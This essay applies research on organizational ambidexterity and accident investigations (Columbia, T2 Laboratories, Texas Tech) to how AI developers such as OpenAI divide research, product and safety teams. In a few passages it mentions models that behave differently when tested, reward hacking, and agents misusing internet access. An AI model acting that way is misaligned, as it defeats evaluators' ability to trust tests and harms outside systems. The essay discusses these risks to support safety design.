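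## Organizational designs for doing both, and the evidence for them

A company that wants both exploration and exploitation has to decide who does each and when. It can give them to separate units (structural ambidexterity), ask the same people to divide their time between them (contextual ambidexterity), or have the whole organization alternate between periods of each (temporal switching). The handoff happens between two departments in the first design, within a team or even within one person's week in the second, and on the date of the switch in the third.

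Many researchers have found that companies combining the two innovate more, grow faster or earn more. But the evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, and almost none of it concerns accidents.

### Separate units under one senior team

In structural ambidexterity, which Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly proposed in 1996, an exploratory unit has its own staff, processes and culture, and sometimes its own building. People mostly stay in their unit. Senior executives divide money among the units and look for ways the units can help each other, so decisions that affect both kinds of work go to the top of the company.

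O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, use USA Today to show why shared leadership matters. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, launched an online news service on a separate floor, with outside recruits and its own incentives. The head of the service sat on Curley's executive team, but the other members saw her unit as a competitor and shared little with it. It ran short of cash and began to lose talented staff. In 2000 Curley kept the online unit separate but gave it a new leader. The heads of the newspaper, the website and a new television unit began meeting every day to review stories. They trained print reporters to broadcast and gave them video cameras. Curley also tied executives' bonuses to growth across all three media and dismissed 40% of his executive team.

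Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker, relied more on one person to connect its units. Its breakthrough projects had their own research, finance and marketing functions, and each team chose its own way of moving from development to manufacturing. All the project leaders reported to one vice president, who knew the existing business well and had close relationships with executives across the company.

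In this design, the handoff usually happens between units, when the main business takes over what the exploratory unit has developed. Gibert and BenMahmoud-Jouini, in *‘I’d Give My Right Arm to Be Ambidextrous’* (2024), studied the managers of four exploration units at large, established companies. Drawing on earlier research, they explain that separation protects such a unit from the parent company's routines but can also stop its knowledge from reaching the rest of the company. Staff in the main business may decide the work is too remote from their own to adopt.

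If an AI developer used this design, a research unit would give a finished model to product staff who had not seen the strange results from testing. They would depend on what the researchers had written down and on the questions executives thought to ask. Executives can settle a dispute over computing budgets, but few would know that one line of instructions can change how often a model attacks outside computers.

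Justin Jansen and colleagues surveyed 230 companies for a 2009 study and, according to Hill, found that two links helped companies with separate units become ambidextrous: close social ties within the senior team, and formal contacts between departments at lower levels. Shared rewards for senior executives did not have this effect, although both USA Today and Ciba Vision had relied on them. The lower-level contacts are probably more useful for passing on information about hazards, because the people who know the details can talk directly.

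### The same people doing both

Gibson and Birkinshaw (2002) point out in *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* that separate units also duplicate effort and can lower morale in the older business. They prefer a unit in which everyone serves existing customers and also watches for change. A salesperson in such a unit might have to choose between an existing account that will meet the quota and a new customer with a slightly different need. The salesperson makes that choice, and management's job is to create conditions in which people choose well.

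Gibson and Birkinshaw took four such conditions from earlier work by Ghoshal and Bartlett: discipline, stretch (the push toward ambitious goals), support and trust. Too much discipline and stretch burns people out, while too much support and trust creates a "country club" atmosphere in which nobody gets much done.

Workers at the NUMMI car plant in California, which used Toyota's production system, combined routine and creative work. They moved between different kinds of task, sometimes within a day, and followed set routines for coming up with improvements, according to a 1999 study by Paul Adler and colleagues. Hill notes that Adler's team credited the results to a high level of training and trust.

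In this design, the same team or person does both kinds of work, so the handoff happens when they stop experimenting and start delivering. Gibson and Birkinshaw acknowledge that roles become ambiguous and that the demands of the existing business typically crowd out other work. At an AI developer, an engineer who had both trained and released a model would still know about an odd test result, but might never write it down in a form others could use, because no colleague would need to ask about it and the engineer would now have a deadline.

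The units that Gibson and Birkinshaw rated as highly ambidextrous controlled risk in very different ways, so an outsider could not infer from the rating alone how a unit handled hazards. In a software consulting unit, many people made decisions on their own, and a manager told the researchers that "moving at this high rate of speed makes it impossible to maintain formal processes". The North American operations of an oil and gas company kept risk assessment and large investments under tight central control but otherwise gave people considerable freedom.

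### Switching between periods

In Duncan's 1976 design, an organization changes its structure as an innovation advances. People work with few written rules and make decisions locally while developing an idea, then add rules and make decisions more centrally when they put it into practice. Duncan allowed the switch to happen either within a unit or across units. In temporal switching, the whole organization switches at the same time.

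Peter Boumgarden, Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger argued in 2012 that large companies do better over the long run by switching in this way than by keeping separate units for exploration and exploitation. As Hill summarizes their explanation, managers can change the formal structure quickly, but habits and informal contacts change more slowly. For a short time after each switch, the company has the new structure and many of the old habits, so it can do both kinds of work well. They inferred this advantage from two long case studies, which is little evidence for a general claim.

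In this design, people and work can stay where they are while the rules and priorities change, and the handoff happens on the date of that change. Christina Bidmon and Siri Boe-Lillegraven observed strategy workshops whose leaders told participants to switch between exploration and exploitation. Participants resisted in what they thought, felt and did, but clear instructions about how to behave reduced the resistance.

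Suppose an AI developer encouraged everyone to experiment until it chose a model for release, then put the whole company on release procedures. An evaluator whose test needed two more weeks might find that the time for experiments was over. The delay that Boumgarden and colleagues saw as an advantage could also be dangerous, because staff might keep changing things informally after the company had started to rely on change control. Many scholars do not count temporal switching as ambidexterity, since the organization does not explore and exploit at the same time.

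A partial overlap between periods of exploration and exploitation may work better than a clean switch. Ming Piao studied disk drive makers from 1980 to 1999, treating the launch of a new form of drive as exploration. Companies that never launched one were less likely to survive. Hill reports that, among those that did, companies that sold both old and new forms for a moderate period were the most likely to survive.

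### Thirty-five breakthrough projects

O'Reilly and Tushman's 2004 article contains the best-known evidence for structural ambidexterity. They and their colleagues studied 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. Seven projects ran inside the regular departments. Nine used cross-functional teams within the company but outside its management hierarchy, and four used independent teams outside both. The other 15 used the ambidextrous design, a separate unit within the senior management hierarchy.

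More than 90% of the ambidextrous projects reached their goals, compared with a quarter of the seven in regular departments and none of those run by cross-functional or independent teams. The article's figures are approximate, since a quarter of seven is not a whole number, but at least 14 of the 15 ambidextrous projects succeeded, against one or two of the other 20. Regular departments did equally well when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one.

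Eleven projects changed design partway through. Of the eight that moved to an ambidextrous design, seven improved substantially, while two of the three that moved away from one got substantially worse. Comparing a project with its own past removes some differences between companies. But managers often reorganize a project because it is doing badly, and some of those projects would have improved anyway. When USA Today added links between its units, it also appointed a new leader, changed bonuses and dismissed executives who disagreed, so no one can tell from this case how much the structure contributed.

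The same case shows how hard it is to classify a design fairly. Between 1995 and 1999, USA Today's online service was a separate unit whose head belonged to the senior team, which sounds like structural ambidexterity. O'Reilly and Tushman describe it as too isolated because the other executives did not support it. That judgment is reasonable, but a researcher who knows that a project failed can easily conclude that its leaders were poorly integrated. If that happened often, it would raise the reported success rate of the ambidextrous design.

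### Surveys of business units and manufacturers

Gibson and Birkinshaw tested contextual ambidexterity with a survey of 4,234 people in 41 business units of ten multinational companies. They measured each unit's alignment, or how well its activities work together toward the same goals, and its adaptability, or how quickly it can reorganize when demands change. These are close to exploitation and exploration but not identical, since a well-aligned unit could be pursuing an experimental goal.

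The researchers then sorted units with similar scores into four groups and compared the groups' performance ratings on a seven-point scale. In the first analysis, managers supplied all the ratings. In a second, managers rated performance, but more junior staff rated alignment and adaptability.

| Group | Units | Performance, all ratings from managers | Performance, ratings from separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
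| Aligned | 7 | 3.21 | 3.41 |
| Adaptive | 11 | 3.74 | 3.88 |
| Moderately ambidextrous | 18 | 4.10 | 4.11 |
| Highly ambidextrous | 5 | 4.60 | 4.13 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst fell by almost half, from 1.39 points to 0.72, and the difference between moderate and high ambidexterity nearly disappeared. Much of the original advantage may therefore have come from managers who thought well of their unit and rated everything about it highly. The remaining differences suggest that units weak in either quality perform worse, but they do not show that moving from moderate to high ambidexterity improves performance.

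The performance ratings were themselves opinions. One item asked whether the organization gave people the opportunity and encouragement to do their best work, which is very close to the support meant to produce ambidexterity. The researchers checked the ratings against company finances and found a correlation of 0.75, but they could do this only for the ten companies as wholes.

The survey also gives limited support to the four conditions. The researchers could not statistically separate discipline from stretch, or support from trust, so they combined each pair into one measure. The aligned units scored lower on both measures than the other three groups, but highly ambidextrous units did not score clearly higher than units that were only adaptive. Most of the aligned units belonged to one company, although the results held when the researchers added units from elsewhere to that group.

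Gibson and Birkinshaw's *The Antecedents, Consequences, and Mediating Role of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Academy of Management Journal, 2004) had 4,195 people in its final data. They concluded that the four conditions improve performance by making a unit more ambidextrous. But people answered at only one point in time, so their answers cannot establish that order of events. Success may also make employees more trusting and give them time to look for new opportunities.

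The first formal test of whether ambidexterity improves a company's performance appeared the same year. In *Exploration vs. Exploitation*, He and Wong compared the innovation strategies of a sample of 206 manufacturing firms with their sales growth. They multiplied each firm's score for exploratory innovation by its score for exploitative innovation, and firms with a higher combined score tended to grow faster. Firms whose two scores were far apart tended to grow more slowly. Hill adds that the firms were in Singapore and Malaysia, that the sales figures covered three years, and that the combined score had a stronger effect than the gap between the two scores.

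### Balance, sum or product

Researchers disagree about what it means to be good at both exploration and exploitation, so He and Wong tested two formulas. Some researchers measure ambidexterity as balance, so a firm scores well if its exploration and exploitation scores are close together. Others add or multiply the two scores.

| | Exploration | Exploitation | Difference | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
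| Firm A | 8 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Firm B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| More ambidextrous firm | | | B | A | Tie |

Firm B ranks higher on balance, where a smaller difference is better, Firm A ranks higher on the sum, and the two tie on the product. A one-point change in a survey score would break the tie. A's product would be 18 if its exploration score were 9, placing it above B, and 14 if the score were 7, placing it below.

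Each formula rests on a different assumption about how exploration and exploitation combine. Researchers who use balance assume that too much of either is harmful. By this measure, though, a firm that scores 1 on both is as ambidextrous as one that scores 10 on both. A sum treats the activities as interchangeable, so a firm can make up for poor exploitation with more exploration. Researchers who use a product assume that each activity becomes more valuable as the other improves, and that a very low score on either limits the firm's performance.

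The choice of measure matters less if exploration and exploitation compete for a fixed budget. If the two scores must add up to 10, every firm has the same sum. The product then equals 25 − d²/4, where d is the difference between the scores, so it ranks firms the same way balance does. Researchers disagree about whether the activities compete this way. A company with one pool of computing power may have to take from one activity to give to the other, while a company that learns from how customers use its product may improve at both.

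Gibson and Birkinshaw's 2002 paper rejected multiplying a unit's alignment and adaptability scores, because a unit with 5 for alignment and 2 for adaptability would get the same result as one with 2 and 5, although the two would have opposite problems. The paper grouped similar units instead, but their 2004 article did multiply the scores.

Qing Cao, Eric Gedajlovic and Hongping Zhang proposed in 2009 that the balance between the two activities and their combined level are separate qualities. Balance protects a firm from the risks of neglecting one activity, while a high combined level lets each activity help the other. Their survey of firms in three Chinese science parks supported this distinction, according to Hill, and a firm's size and the resources available in its industry affected the two qualities differently. Studies that use different formulas may disagree because they measured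 different qualities.

### The combined evidence and a major exception

Paulina Junni and colleagues pooled earlier studies in a 2013 meta-analysis and found a positive, statistically significant relationship between ambidexterity and performance overall. The relationship was stronger in fast-changing industries, in studies of larger organizational units, and where researchers had added or multiplied the scores for exploration and exploitation.

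The association was also stronger where performance was measured by opinion and in several kinds of study design, including those that collected all their data at one time. Hill cautions that most of the studies either collected their data this way or followed performance for only a few years. Gibson and Birkinshaw's result shrank in their second analysis, where the same people no longer rated both sides of the comparison, which suggests one reason for concern. Pooling many studies reduces random error but does not remove a bias they share.

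In a 2014 paper, Uriel Stettner and Dovev Lavie studied the products, alliances and acquisitions of 190 US software firms from 1990 to 2001. The firms did not benefit from balancing exploration and exploitation within their own organization, within their alliances or within their acquisitions. They did better when they divided the two activities among these channels, especially when they exploited internally and explored through other companies.

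This result is a problem for recommending either separate units or divided time, since both designs keep exploration inside the company. It suggests that other firms may be better at exploration, not that a firm can ignore it. An AI developer that relied on other firms to explore would face an even harder handoff, because it would have to learn about hazards from a partner or a newly acquired company, whose staff might have reasons not to disclose them.

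Studies that track companies over time also show that ambidexterity can stop improving returns. Johannes Luger, Sebastian Raisch and Markus Schimmer used press releases to measure exploration and exploitation in the global insurance industry from 1999 to 2014. Insurers that kept both high earned better returns while the industry changed gradually, but worse returns when it changed abruptly. Firms also tended to persist with ambidexterity once they had adopted it, as they do with exploration or exploitation alone.

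Researchers know even less about which design is best. Sebastian Fourné and colleagues combined 113 studies in 2019 and confirmed few of their predictions, but found signs that separate units suit high-technology industries and divided time suits services. In a survey of small and medium-sized German firms, Alexander Zimmermann and colleagues found that the most ambidextrous had either a suitable structure or a supportive context, but not both. Hill also describes a case study of the hearing-aid maker Oticon, which deliberately combined the two for three decades.

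### From performance to safety

To learn whether ambidexterity causes success, researchers need to study companies that tried it and failed, but case studies have often left these out. Constantine Andriopoulos and Marianne Lewis, for example, chose five product design firms for a 2009 study because the firms had stayed profitable and won awards for innovation. Such a study can describe how successful firms manage competing demands, but it cannot show that other firms would succeed by copying them, because failed firms may have managed those demands in the same way.

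Ambidexterity and performance may also be correlated because profitable firms can afford a separate research unit or time for staff to experiment, while struggling firms may cut both. Ambidextrous firms would then perform better even if ambidexterity had no effect. The studies that follow companies for years are less prone to this problem than one-time surveys, but managers still choose a design for reasons that may also affect performance.

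Even a convincing effect on sales would not settle the safety question, because a company can prosper while harming outsiders. Market value and return on equity also don't reflect that harm until an accident becomes expensive for the company. The software consultants who moved too fast for formal processes scored well on Gibson and Birkinshaw's measures, but one person there compared the business to a Ferrari engine that could burn out at any minute.

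Adding accident counts to the usual surveys would not help much, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose that half of He and Wong's 206 firms had a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and the other half had a 2% chance. Over three years, researchers would expect about three accidents in the safer half and six in the other. That difference could easily arise by chance, so they could miss a doubling of the risk. To detect it, they would need to count more frequent events, such as near misses, or study industries that have kept accident records for decades.

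## How other hazardous fields combine experiment with reliable operation

Accident investigators have examined failures in spaceflight and chemistry in much more detail than a survey of business units allows. They rarely study the uneventful years, so their reports cannot show which organizational design is safest. But the reports record who knew about a hazard beforehand, what they did about it, and which rules failed.

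### Is safety a kind of exploitation?

Exploitation seems at first to be safer than exploration, because operational discipline makes results more predictable. If reliability comes from routine, a company should become safer by exploring less.

Farjoun (2010), in *Beyond Dualism*, disagrees with this division, arguing that stability and change contradict each other but also make each other possible. Management scholars generally treat stability, reliability and exploitation as incompatible with change, innovation and exploration. Yet experimenting can make work more reliable, as when a pilot practices engine failures in a simulator so that real flights stay uneventful. Stable routines can also support exploration, since a chemist who always calibrates an instrument in the same way can trust a surprising reading and follow it up.

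Organizations can do some exploration of this kind at very little cost and without having a disaster of their own. *Five ways to safely learn about and mitigate serious blowups*, a blog post for managers of legal departments, quotes a passage from Farjoun's article with examples that include contingency plans, drills, after-action reviews and learning from other people's failures.

Research on high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few accidents, supports Farjoun's view. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of a space shuttle, used this research to assess NASA and compared it with the US Navy's nuclear reactor program. By then the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. The program had strict technical requirements and recorded the reasons for each one. Its leaders also asked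 for bad news and minority opinions. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to examine it critically themselves. Since 1996 the program had taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's 1986 Challenger accident.

These habits address the problem in March's simulation, where learning stops once everyone agrees. But the Navy's record cannot show which of its practices prevented accidents, and its engineers understood reactors far better than anyone understands a new AI model. The board also considered the more pessimistic normal accident theory, which holds that complex technology makes some failures inevitable, and took from it the warning that extra layers of protection can add complexity and create new ways to fail.

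Safety therefore needs both exploitation, so that people take known precautions every time, and exploration, to find hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

### Matching the approach to the activity

The balance an activity needs between experiment and reliable operation depends partly on how predictable the activity is. In *Safer Healthcare*, Vincent and Amalberti (2016) describe three approaches to managing risk, which they acknowledge are less distinct in practice.

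| Approach | Attitude to risk | What safety depends on | Typical activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-adaptive | Accept it as part of the work | The skill and resilience of experts | Deep-sea fishing, Himalayan mountaineering |
| High-reliability | Manage it | Teams that notice problems and adapt | Firefighting, scheduled surgery |
| Ultra-safe | Avoid it where possible | Standard procedures and outside control | Civil aviation, radiotherapy |

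Amalberti (2022), in *Approaches to Safety*, places hazardous activities on a scale by risk of death, from about one in 100 to one in a million, with Himalayan mountaineering near the dangerous end and civil aviation near the safe end. He marks one in a million as a limit that no system has passed.

Airline-style restrictions would not suit every field. A fishing captain who could sail only under them would catch very little. In a conference abstract, Amalberti argues that the right approach depends on the requirements of the task, and that imposing an unsuitable one is counterproductive. An organization can change the task's requirements and then adopt a different approach, or keep them and make local improvements. An airline can cancel a flight in a storm, for example, while a trauma surgeon has to treat whoever arrives.

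An AI developer is closer to the airline in that it can usually postpone an experiment, but its researchers cannot write a complete procedure for studying a model whose abilities they do not know. Under the scheme, different parts of the same experiment might therefore need different approaches. Researchers could adapt their questions as they learn more, while fixed rules govern the model's internet access and passwords. This application goes beyond Vincent and Amalberti, who wrote about healthcare.

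Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues argue in *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* that to become ultra-safe, medicine would have to limit workers' discretion and autonomy, and doctors would have to stop thinking of themselves as individual craftsmen. Many AI researchers would presumably object to the same changes.

### A developmental vehicle on an operational schedule

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart during reentry on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing, and hot gas entered through the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA and the country had treated the shuttle as fully operational, although it was still a developmental vehicle. In March's terms, NASA moved to exploitation before it had done enough exploration.

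Engineers and managers had known for years that the space shuttle's external tank shed foam. It may have done so on every mission, and foam came off the left bipod ramp on 10% of the flights for which visible evidence existed, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003). But NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off. It also had no qualified way to inspect a tank's foam before flight without damaging it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

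The shuttle's design requirements already prohibited foam loss, but the rule failed because managers gradually came to accept violations. With each safe return, foam seemed more like a maintenance problem and less like a danger to the crew. A few months before Columbia's last flight, a large piece of bipod foam hit one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers asked engineers to explore a redesign but, as Spaceflight Now reported, did not classify the event as an anomaly that would restrict further flights. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*, shuttle manager Ron Dittemore later described it as "a turnaround processing issue", meaning a matter of repairs between flights.

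Managers were also under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station on time. Debris hit about 100 of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles on an average flight, so another impact did not look unusual, although the foam looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. The launch video of Columbia should have changed managers' minds, because the foam had hit the shuttle in a way nobody had seen before.

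During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers assessing damage to the shuttle wanted pictures of it in orbit, but managers decided they didn't need any. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers spent at least as much time making sure people followed the proper channels as finding out why the engineers wanted the pictures. NASA had plenty of routine, but its managers showed little curiosity about what might be wrong.

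The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *A Look Ahead* (2003) called on NASA to search relentlessly for the next failing part and collect better data, without loosening the rules for a developmental vehicle. It recommended that NASA prohibit unjustified departures from design standards and have engineers independent of schedules and budgets control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. An AI developer could make NASA's mistake by treating a model's release as proof that the model no longer needs close study.

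### From one litre to 2,450 gallons

T2 Laboratories, a chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, had never recognized that its process could cause a runaway reaction, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009). NASA would have considered such knowledge basic. On December 19, 2007, T2's reactor exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four employees and injuring 32 people, most of whom worked at nearby businesses.

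T2 made a fuel additive using a process that one of its two owners, a chemist, had developed from old patents. He ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. The mixture never exceeded 380°F (193°C) in these tests, and he saw no extreme release of heat. Investigators later tested the recipe and found a second, much more violent reaction that began above 390°F (199°C).

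The production reactor held 2,450 gallons (roughly 9,300 litres). A reacting mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through the surface of the vessel. If the production reactor had been the same shape as the laboratory one, it would have had about 440 times the surface area and 9,300 times the volume, or about one twenty-first as much cooling surface per litre. The laboratory reactor had needed no cooling, so running it showed little about how much cooling production would require.

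The early production batches supplied much better evidence. Three of the first ten released heat unexpectedly, and the fifth ran out of control. T2 changed the recipe for each of these batches, so it never repeated one to isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the other owner, a chemical engineer, told investors that the plant had started up successfully. At Batch 42 the company increased the batch size by a third, with no record of further safety analysis. It then made more than 130 batches at that size before one exploded.

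A design consultant had said T2 needed a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team works through the ways a process could depart from its design. Investigators found no evidence that T2 did one. Runaway reactions have well-documented causes, including loss of cooling, so a thorough study would probably have led the company to test the reaction further. Federal process-safety rules, which require hazard analysis and a program for managing changes, did not cover the chemicals T2 used in that step.

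Neither of T2's owners appears to have known about the second reaction, so a better handoff would not have informed employees of it. The same small group developed the process and ran the plant, as in contextual ambidexterity, but had never found the reaction in its experiments. The company does seem to have lost one piece of safety knowledge. Its earlier operating procedures included emergency instructions for a loss of cooling, but the procedures in use on the day of the explosion did not.

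The reactor also had a rupture disk, a plate that breaks to release excess pressure. T2 had sized it for normal operation, and employees recalled that it was set to break at 400 pounds per square inch. A disk set to break at 75 pounds would probably have relieved the pressure before the second reaction began. This shows why reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) contrasts high-reliability practices with treating the system as a whole, and credits the latter with much lower accident rates in aviation and other industries.

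MFG Chemical made a similar mistake. It tested a process at laboratory scale to increase yield and reduce cost, ran three batches in a 30-gallon reactor, and then used a different recipe in a 4,000-gallon reactor. The first full batch ran out of control in April 2004 and released a toxic cloud that sent 154 people to a hospital.

### A limit nobody wrote down

A serious accident happened at Texas Tech University before anyone had tried to make a product. On January 7, 2010, a chemical detonated while a graduate student was stirring it. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The university was studying new explosive compounds for a government program on detecting explosives. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that the professors had set a sensible limit, but many students did not know about it.

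The two professors in charge had told some students to make no more than 100 milligrams of a compound at a time, but never put the limit in writing. They assumed that senior students would tell newer ones. None of the students whom investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit. Most thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

The injured student and a first-year student needed enough of the compound for several tests. They worried that separate batches might give different results, so they decided to make a single batch of about ten grams, 100 times the professors' limit. This was reasonable from a research point of view, because it would make the results easier to compare. The students had also found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and assumed the same was true of larger amounts. No policy required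 them to consult the professors before changing the scale.

The injured student had witnessed an earlier near miss, in which a colleague mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor immediately divided it into smaller portions, but nobody reported the incident outside the research groups or turned it into a written rule. Seeing the mistake corrected did not give the student a procedure for deciding when a batch was too large.

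University safety inspectors often found violations in the chemistry laboratories but could not close them. Their office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over the professors' research. Some professors saw the inspections as an attempt to build a case against them. After the accident, the university moved the safety office under the vice president for research. An outside review board recommended a limit of 500 milligrams for the whole program, and Texas Tech's professors chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories. Work in those laboratories stopped for about four months.

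A guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of which the board reproduced, recommends different methods for different stages of work. For research and development, it recommends less rigid methods, such as asking "what if?" about each step, instead of checklists or HAZOPs. Once a process reaches a pilot plant, it recommends both checklists and HAZOPs. Texas Tech's students were not required to use any of these methods, but the accident does not show that a laboratory should operate like a factory. A written limit and a requirement to ask before exceeding it would have left the students free to choose almost everything else about the experiment.

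### Precautions set by the hazard

At Texas Tech, the agreements covering the explosives program required committees to approve recombinant DNA research before it began, but did not require such approval for experiments with explosives. After the accident, the university extended its biosafety committee's reviews to explosive materials. The committee included two members from outside the university.

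For microbiology labs, guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health defines four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults. Level 4 is for dangerous and exotic agents that can cause fatal disease, which often has no vaccine or treatment. Precautions range from basic measures such as handwashing at Level 1 to sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply at Level 4.

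The required biosafety level depends on the microbe and the planned work. A laboratory can usually test clinical samples that may contain HIV at Level 2, but needs Level 3 to produce the virus in large volumes. Calling the work research does not lower the level, so a student with a new hypothesis and a technician running a routine test need much the same protection if they handle the same microbe in the same way.

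In this system, staff assess the hazard before starting work, and the agent's identity gives them much of the information they need. If a new agent is closely related to one that requires Level 4, laboratories keep it at that level until they have enough data to decide otherwise.

The system can still fail when people are wrong about what they are handling. In June 2014, a high-containment CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to laboratories with fewer precautions without establishing reliably enough that its treatment had killed all the bacteria. The recipients believed the samples were harmless and took precautions to match, and dozens of people may have been exposed to live bacteria.

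### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Physical size makes some chemical hazards easier to notice. T2 needed a new site, a large reactor and more than two years to move from laboratory tests to production, which gave its owners many opportunities to review the risk. An AI developer, by contrast, can start many copies of a model in minutes. Computing power is also a poor guide to danger, because a small experiment with internet access and stolen passwords may do more damage than a large training run on an isolated network.

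Chemists also have a better list of what can go wrong than AI developers do. Investigators at T2 considered six possible causes of the runaway reaction and found only insufficient cooling credible. AI developers know some of the ways models misbehave, such as reward hacking, but nobody has a complete list. A microbiologist usually knows which agent is in the tube before choosing the precautions, whereas AI developers may discover a dangerous ability only after training a model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

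Unlike a chemical, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. This is one reason Apollo could conclude so little from its tests of Astra, and more tests of the same kind might not solve the problem. The CDC's anthrax mistake is a closer comparison than T2 here, because the recipients relied on a claim of safety that the evidence did not justify.

Slower change also makes experience more useful. The Navy can apply lessons from one reactor to others for decades, while an AI developer may replace a model within months. By the time it has a substantial record of incidents with one model, its staff may be working with another that fails differently. But a long record can mislead, as it did when years of safe Shuttle landings made the foam seem less dangerous than it was.

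Software has some advantages, however. T2's reactor exploded ten minutes after its operator asked for help. Engineers can often stop a training run in that time and resume it later from a saved checkpoint. They can also record a model's actions automatically, whereas the Texas Tech students' notebooks had no dates and sometimes omitted quantities. But stopping a run does not undo anything an agent has already done on someone else's computer, so a developer needs other safeguards too.

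## How AI developers divide research, product and safety staff

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, much as Texas Tech did with its safety office after a laboratory explosion in 2010. The investigators of the Columbia space shuttle accident had recommended that NASA have engineers who were independent of schedules and budgets, which is nearly the opposite arrangement.

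AI developers have tried versions of both, and they reorganize so often that any description of them needs a date. They rarely use the terms of ambidexterity theory, so any label from it is approximate.

### OpenAI's research and applied groups

In November 2026 OpenAI had two main technical groups. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, led research, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the president, led the applied organization, which builds and runs products. Brockman had taken on product work in April, when Fidji Simo, then head of applications, went on medical leave, and he kept it when she gave up the role in July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). This is roughly structural ambidexterity, with both groups under Sam Altman, the chief executive.

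Brockman also connects the groups through his own experience, much as one vice president did at Ciba Vision. In July he told reporters that he had spent the previous year on computing and on building models (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). When he announced a new head of revenue in August, he said the hire would turn what OpenAI had learned into "repeatable execution", which is very close to what March meant by exploitation.

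Until November 2026, OpenAI's robotics team was an exception to this division, with researchers, applied staff and hardware engineers in one unit. OpenAI then broke it up, moving the researchers to Chen's organization and the applied and hardware teams to Brockman's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), which drew on Fortune's reporting. OpenAI said it wanted to speed up the work, and that its researchers had changed their minds about how to do it. Early in the year they had expected progress to come from models like Sora, its video generator, which has to represent the physical world to make realistic video. They later found that general models such as GPT-6 Astra could control robots directly.

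That view has some outside support. In an Nvidia study of simulated robots, an agent built on Astra succeeded at 74.8% of object-handling tasks, compared with 51% for the best specialized model. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI now sees robotics as one more use of general intelligence, like coding. If so, a separate unit is less useful, as in O'Reilly and Tushman's cases where a new product directly replaced an old one.

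Money may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to dismantle its standalone robotics team. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that Altman had told employees to drop "side quests" while the company moved computing power between projects and prepared to go public. OpenAI had also cut back Sora. A company under that kind of pressure has reasons to describe a cut as a change of method. However, Ryan also reports that Altman hopes to show a humanoid robot in 2027, so OpenAI does not seem to have given up on robots.

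The split created a new boundary. Shi points out that language models are slow and run on distant servers, so a robot that depends on one needs a constant connection. Suppose researchers notice that a model makes dangerous movements when the connection lags. The hardware engineers would probably have heard about it from a colleague when they were all on one team, but now Chen's organization has to report it to Brockman's.

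*Framework for disruptive AI/ML Innovation* (Verleyen and McGinnis, 2022), a rare attempt to apply ambidexterity theory to AI teams, favors this kind of separation. The two wrote it at Raytheon Technologies, an aerospace and defense company where AI supports other products. They propose one group to develop new AI products and another to validate, maintain and gradually improve them. The second group also sends ideas for new research back to the first. Verleyen and McGinnis say companies often prefer separate units because AI innovation takes a high level of expertise. This argument about skill is reasonable, but they do not test it or consider what the maintenance group would need to know about hazards.

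### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI once applied a similar division to safety work. In December 2023, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, its Safety Systems team worked on preventing misuse of existing models and products, while its Superalignment team worked on the safety of future superintelligent models. In March's terms, Safety Systems mostly did exploitation and Superalignment did exploration. When OpenAI announced Superalignment in 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

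The exploratory team lasted about a year. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He also said that his team had struggled to get computing power. March would have predicted this outcome for work with distant and uncertain returns, although this account comes from someone who left in protest.

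Several other teams with a broad view of risk have since closed or changed shape.

| Team | Purpose | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI more capable than all humans combined | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very powerful AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 and moved its members to other teams |
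| Mission Alignment | Apparently succeed Superalignment | OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assess catastrophic risks from new models | Responsibility went to separate leads for each subject by August 2026, but OpenAI denies disbanding the team |
| Safety Systems | Prevent misuse, and later also align models and test for dangerous capabilities | It has reported to a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

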